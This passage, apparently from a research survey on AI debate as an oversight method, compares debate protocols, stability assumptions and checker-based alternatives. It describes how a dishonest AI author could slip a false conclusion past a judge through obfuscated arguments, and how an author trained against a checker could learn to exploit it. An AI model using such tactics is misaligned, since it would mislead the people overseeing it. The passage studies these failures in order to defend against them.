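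Length isn't a reliable warning sign, because honest arguments were long too. Two had already reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, so a full version could have 60 or more. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 60 claims, and the doubts are independent, there is only a 55% chance that all are true.

Ordinary refereeing has some protection against obfuscated arguments, because the author bears the burden of proof. A referee who reads "no number in this range divides N" can ask for the calculation and reject the paper if there isn't one. In a debate, the author gets credit for such a claim unless the opponent refutes it.

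Researchers use debate despite that risk because some honest arguments are too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach a conclusion through a short computation that people can't follow, while the version people can check is too long for the AI to produce.

### Writing out everything

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by requiring the author to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent looks for a wrong step, and a person needs to judge only the disputed part. An author trying to pass off a huge composite number as prime would have to list an impossible number of divisions.

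They prove that, under suitable assumptions, the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The simplest version assumes that people always answer the same question the same way, and a more general version allows their answers to vary at random.

The main assumption is that a complete argument exists and is short enough for the author to write. Mathematicians already expect this of a proof, so the protocol suits proofs better than it suits a forecast based on experience. The theorem also depends on the human judgments being right. For example, Kelley wins if the person deciding the dispute thinks "one more ancestor" is obviously true.

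### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the short form of debate by giving the opponent an easier job. Instead of finding the false part, the opponent estimates how likely each part is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. The author states a conclusion, and the opponent, here called the estimator, gives the probability that it is true.
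2. The author says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the conclusion into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for these claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The author picks one of the smaller claims, and the two debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 with that claim and its probability.
5. They continue until a person can judge the claim directly.

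The author gains by correctly naming the direction of an error, and gains more when the error is larger. It loses by naming the wrong direction.

Suppose a dishonest author divides a false conclusion into ten claims, and nobody can tell which one of them is false. The estimator rates the conclusion as false but gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the author picks is probably true, so the 90% estimate was only slightly too low and the author gains little.

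But a dishonest estimator could treat a sound proof the same way, calling the conclusion false and each of the ten steps 90% likely. Each step's estimate would then be off by only a tenth, although the verdict on the proof would be completely wrong. To protect honest authors, the theorem requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about its parts can't have a large effect on its conclusion.

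An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is judged wrongly with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If a conclusion rests on a majority of medical studies and two thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. In a proof with ten necessary steps, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error at each step can guarantee that one of them fails.

This difference matters because training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 64 debates for the medical conclusion and 1,000 for the proof. An opponent who picked one of ten steps at random at each level would also need about 1,000 debates to find a flaw, so the protocol has no advantage over random picking when every step of a proof is necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical claims might need Lean proofs, with debate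 reserved for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The result rests on other assumptions too:

- The honest author can correctly answer every smaller claim in its own argument.
- Training reaches the intended equilibrium. The theorem then covers the average over many questions, so the judge can still get a particular question wrong.
- Training can find a good estimator. The proof establishes that one exists, but constructs it with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it.
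- The author divides each claim into only a few parts. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q parts, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

If an argument isn't stable, an honest author may lose, but an honest estimator can still beat a dishonest author on average. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting sound arguments.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability limited changes in conditional probabilities, when it should have limited changes in the probability of each claim by itself. The last three authors on the revised paper, dated July 2026, found and corrected the mistake.

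### Can one author be enough?

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects to the premises of debate. Debate requires two models of equal ability, the right incentives for both, and at least one model that tells the truth. Training may not provide any of these. For example, if both debaters come from the same model, they may miss the same flaw.

Their alternative uses a single untrusted author and a checker who verifies a small sample of the human judgments behind the conclusion. It works if the conclusion is robust, meaning that a small fraction of wrong judgments wouldn't change it. The author then can't change the result without falsifying enough judgments for the checker to catch one in the sample.

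Chen and colleagues also explain that this can't work when the conclusion depends on every judgment being right, because the checker then has to verify them all. Most proofs are like this, since one false step can leave the theorem unproved. An author could add independent proofs of the same theorem so that one error no longer matters, but the checker would then have to make sure the proofs don't share a false lemma.

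### Formats that have faced trained authors

Researchers have tested only a few formats on authors trained to satisfy them. Kirchner and colleagues used ordinary step-by-step solutions ending in a number, as did Kim and Lee. Shao and colleagues trained a model to write proofs and grade them, and OpenAI trained one to confess when it broke an instruction. The results for debate over derivations are mostly theoretical. According to Kirchner and colleagues, the main debate experiments up to 2024 mostly used questions about a fictional story, where the debaters could support their answers with quotations.

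In the main studies of hierarchical proofs, modules, case lists and weak-step flags, nobody rewarded the author for getting past the checker. These studies can show that a format exposes honest mistakes, but an author trained to pass the check may make different ones.

The test needs authors that adapt to the checker, so planting errors in existing proofs wouldn't settle the question. A better experiment would train two copies of the same model as authors, one against a modular checker and the other against an ordinary one. At regular intervals, specialists not involved in the training would grade a sample of the proofs each checker accepts. If the share of flawed proofs in a checker's samples rises while the scores it gives also rise, the author has learned to exploit that checker.
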